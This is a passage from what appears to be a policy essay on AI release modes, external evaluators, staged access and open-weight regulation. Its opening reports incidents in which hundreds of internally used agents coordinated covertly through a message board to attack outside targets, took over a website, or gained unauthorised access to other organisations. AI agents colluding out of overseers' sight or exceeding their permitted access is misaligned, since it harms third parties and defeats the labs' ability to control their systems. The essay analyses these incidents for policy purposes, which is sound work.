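OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately shared information on a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company did not stop the activity.

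The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident* (2026) describes another case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

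These incidents show that a model can harm people outside the lab even if it has no customers. A rule that leads a lab to keep a model in-house removes the risk of misuse by customers but leaves the risk of accidents. The rule may even increase that risk if the lab relies on the model more heavily because it can't sell it. The incidents don't show, however, that releasing the models would have been safer. A lab has to test a model before it can responsibly release it in any form, and a published model with the same faults could have caused the same accident on thousands of computers.

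European regulators are now examining whether their law covers such accidents. The EU's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 and lead to fines. But Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. If it does not apply, a lab will face heavier European duties for selling a model than for losing control of one it never sold.

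### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders used to see frontier models mainly around the time of release. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before launch. Testing tied to release does not cover models that a lab never plans to release, or the months when a lab may use a model internally before releasing it.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, whether or not a release was due. METR intends to repeat this periodically.

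Anthropic went further that October and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

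Two METR publications from November show what such access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning about AI that automates AI research. Outsiders could not have raised that doubt using only public information.

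The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell models, but other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning.

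Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR examines Anthropic under an agreement with the company. METR can warn the public, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop using a model.

### Whether defenders used their head start

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the largest trial of using staged access to give defenders a head start. Some defenders benefited quickly. For example, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser that month fixed 271 flaws found with the model.

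The model found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. When Anthropic announced the programme, it reported that more than 99% of these flaws were still unpatched. Some delay was inevitable because maintainers had only just received the reports.

Mythos Preview's lead over rival models was short. Willison describes ExploitGym, a test published on 11 May 2026 with 898 tasks based on real flaws. Mythos Preview solved 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other models solved fewer than 15. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on sale in April, though with safeguards that make it harder to use for attacks.

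Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers fix 40 a week. If attackers get a similar model after five weeks, 800 flaws remain, but if they get one after six months, almost none do. This delay therefore protects people more if the lab also pays for repairs, or if the maintainers can use AI to write the patches. Users also have to install the patches promptly, since a patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes.

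Firms outside the programme had none of these benefits. Willison argues that unequal access to strong models is already making it harder to secure software. A small hospital supplier, for example, may use code that no selected company has checked. A lab can reduce this problem by quickly giving more defenders access, but each addition makes a leak more likely. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems.

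Evidence so far suggests that the head start helped well-staffed projects such as Firefox, but there is no good measure of how many attacks it prevented. It would probably help less against biological misuse, because those defences take far longer to prepare.

Staged access can also precede an open release. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and offered the model through an API. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This order gives defenders some warning and lets the developer withhold the weights if testers find something alarming.

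### Switching to a foreign model

If attackers can soon download an equally capable model from someone else, withholding a model mostly delays the harm. Suppose the hypothetical lab's open release would cause its $80 million of expected harm evenly over two years. If another lab publishes an equally dangerous model after six months, withholding prevents at most $20 million of that harm, or $10 million if the other lab publishes after three months.

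Recent estimates put the real gap in that range. Özcan and colleagues found that the best open models performed about 15% worse than closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. The gap varies by task, and a year later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on coding. Open models are further behind the labs' strongest internal models, so withholding one of those gives more time before open models catch up.

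Many programmers have already switched to Chinese models. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for American models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models, Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly use in the year to late 2025 and approached 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's users choose models more freely than most companies do, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

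Companies that switch for legitimate purposes need not cause harm, but they may end up with a less well-protected model, as the American tests of DeepSeek suggest. Switching also weakens American rules, because fewer of the models in use come from labs those rules govern.

American and European governments have limited power over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and lets the Commission restrict or recall a model. A Chinese lab that earns money in Europe has a reason to comply, but one that only posts free weights might ignore a fine or a recall. American export rules generally exclude information that is already public, and a Chinese model is not an American export.

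Governments have more power over the companies that supply a developer or host its models than over the developer itself. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right chokepoints. One is chips, where controls affect a lab before it has trained anything. Constantin notes that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Another is hosting sites and cloud companies. Hugging Face has to obey American and European law, and could remove a model or refuse to run it for suspicious users. That would have stopped the malware that contacted Qwen through Hugging Face's API.

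A rule for hosts would not stop a capable attacker, who could download the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, and run them on their own machines. Such rules therefore work best against casual misuse, such as fake nude images, and against criminals who cannot afford their own hardware. Cloud companies are a more useful control on the largest models than on small ones, because the largest models need expensive servers.

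### A possible standard of care

A negligence court would need some idea of what a careful publisher does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, offers one that does not assume the developer can monitor its users. It places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips or maliciously fine-tunes the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to receive reports of problems |
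| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions | Restrict or stage access, or host the model while considering publication |
| Red | The model crosses a line for an unacceptable danger | Suspend or postpone release |

To judge how dangerous a model is, the developer has to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. This means testing the model as it stands, and also trying to remove its safeguards and fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks. The developer also compares the results with what people can already do using other models and tools. An open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because nobody can filter its answers or ban its users.

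How much evaluation a model needs depends on how strong it is. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while a model far behind them needs only a simpler evaluation. This would spare most nonprofits and universities the expense of full testing. Developers should also review whether a series of releases has added up to a large risk. This partly addresses the problem with marginal risk, which is that each release looks harmless compared with the one before.

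A court could use much of this framework directly, asking whether the developer tested a stripped version of the model, considered a safer release mode, and filtered the training data where practical. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so critics cannot easily accuse it of writing rules to protect a closed business. This answers part of the complaint that customs of care come only from closed labs.

One developer's participation does not make the framework an industry custom, but courts can require more precautions than an industry usually takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for storm losses because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

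The framework is less useful for borderline cases. Applying it requires an overall judgement about the model's abilities, its likely users, where they will use it and society's ability to cope, with no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework also doesn't settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm, which a court would have to decide first. Legislators could settle that question and use the framework's tests as conditions for a safe harbour.

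### Which switches reduce harm

| Change | Probable effect on harm |
|---|---|
| From open weights to hosted access, when no open model is comparable | Reduces it, for as long as the lead lasts |
| From open weights to hosted access, when attackers can download a similar model | Mostly moves it to the other model |
| From unfiltered to filtered open weights | Reduces biological risk more than hacking risk |
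| From hosted to staged access, for a model that finds software flaws | Reduces it if defenders patch the flaws in time |
| From hosted access to internal-only use | Prevents misuse by customers, but leaves accidents and reduces outside scrutiny |
| From an American open model to a foreign one | Moves it, and may increase it if the foreign model has weaker safeguards |

The first change has the strongest support, because hosts have repeatedly caught misuse that the publisher of an open model could not have seen. It matters most for the few models that are clearly more capable than anything attackers can download. For a model that is months behind, a rule against publishing it would hurt researchers and small companies more than it would hurt criminals.

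Delay is still valuable when defenders can use the time or the possible harm is very large. Three months might be enough to patch a widely used browser. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, even a short delay could be worth more than the benefits of releasing it immediately.

The case for restricting a hosted model to internal use is the weakest. Hosts can already block individual users and withdraw a model, so closing it to all outside users prevents only the misuse that monitoring misses. Preventing that misuse could justify withholding a model that would let a single undetected user kill many people. Labs would do better to keep hosting most other models and spend the effort on controlling their own agents.
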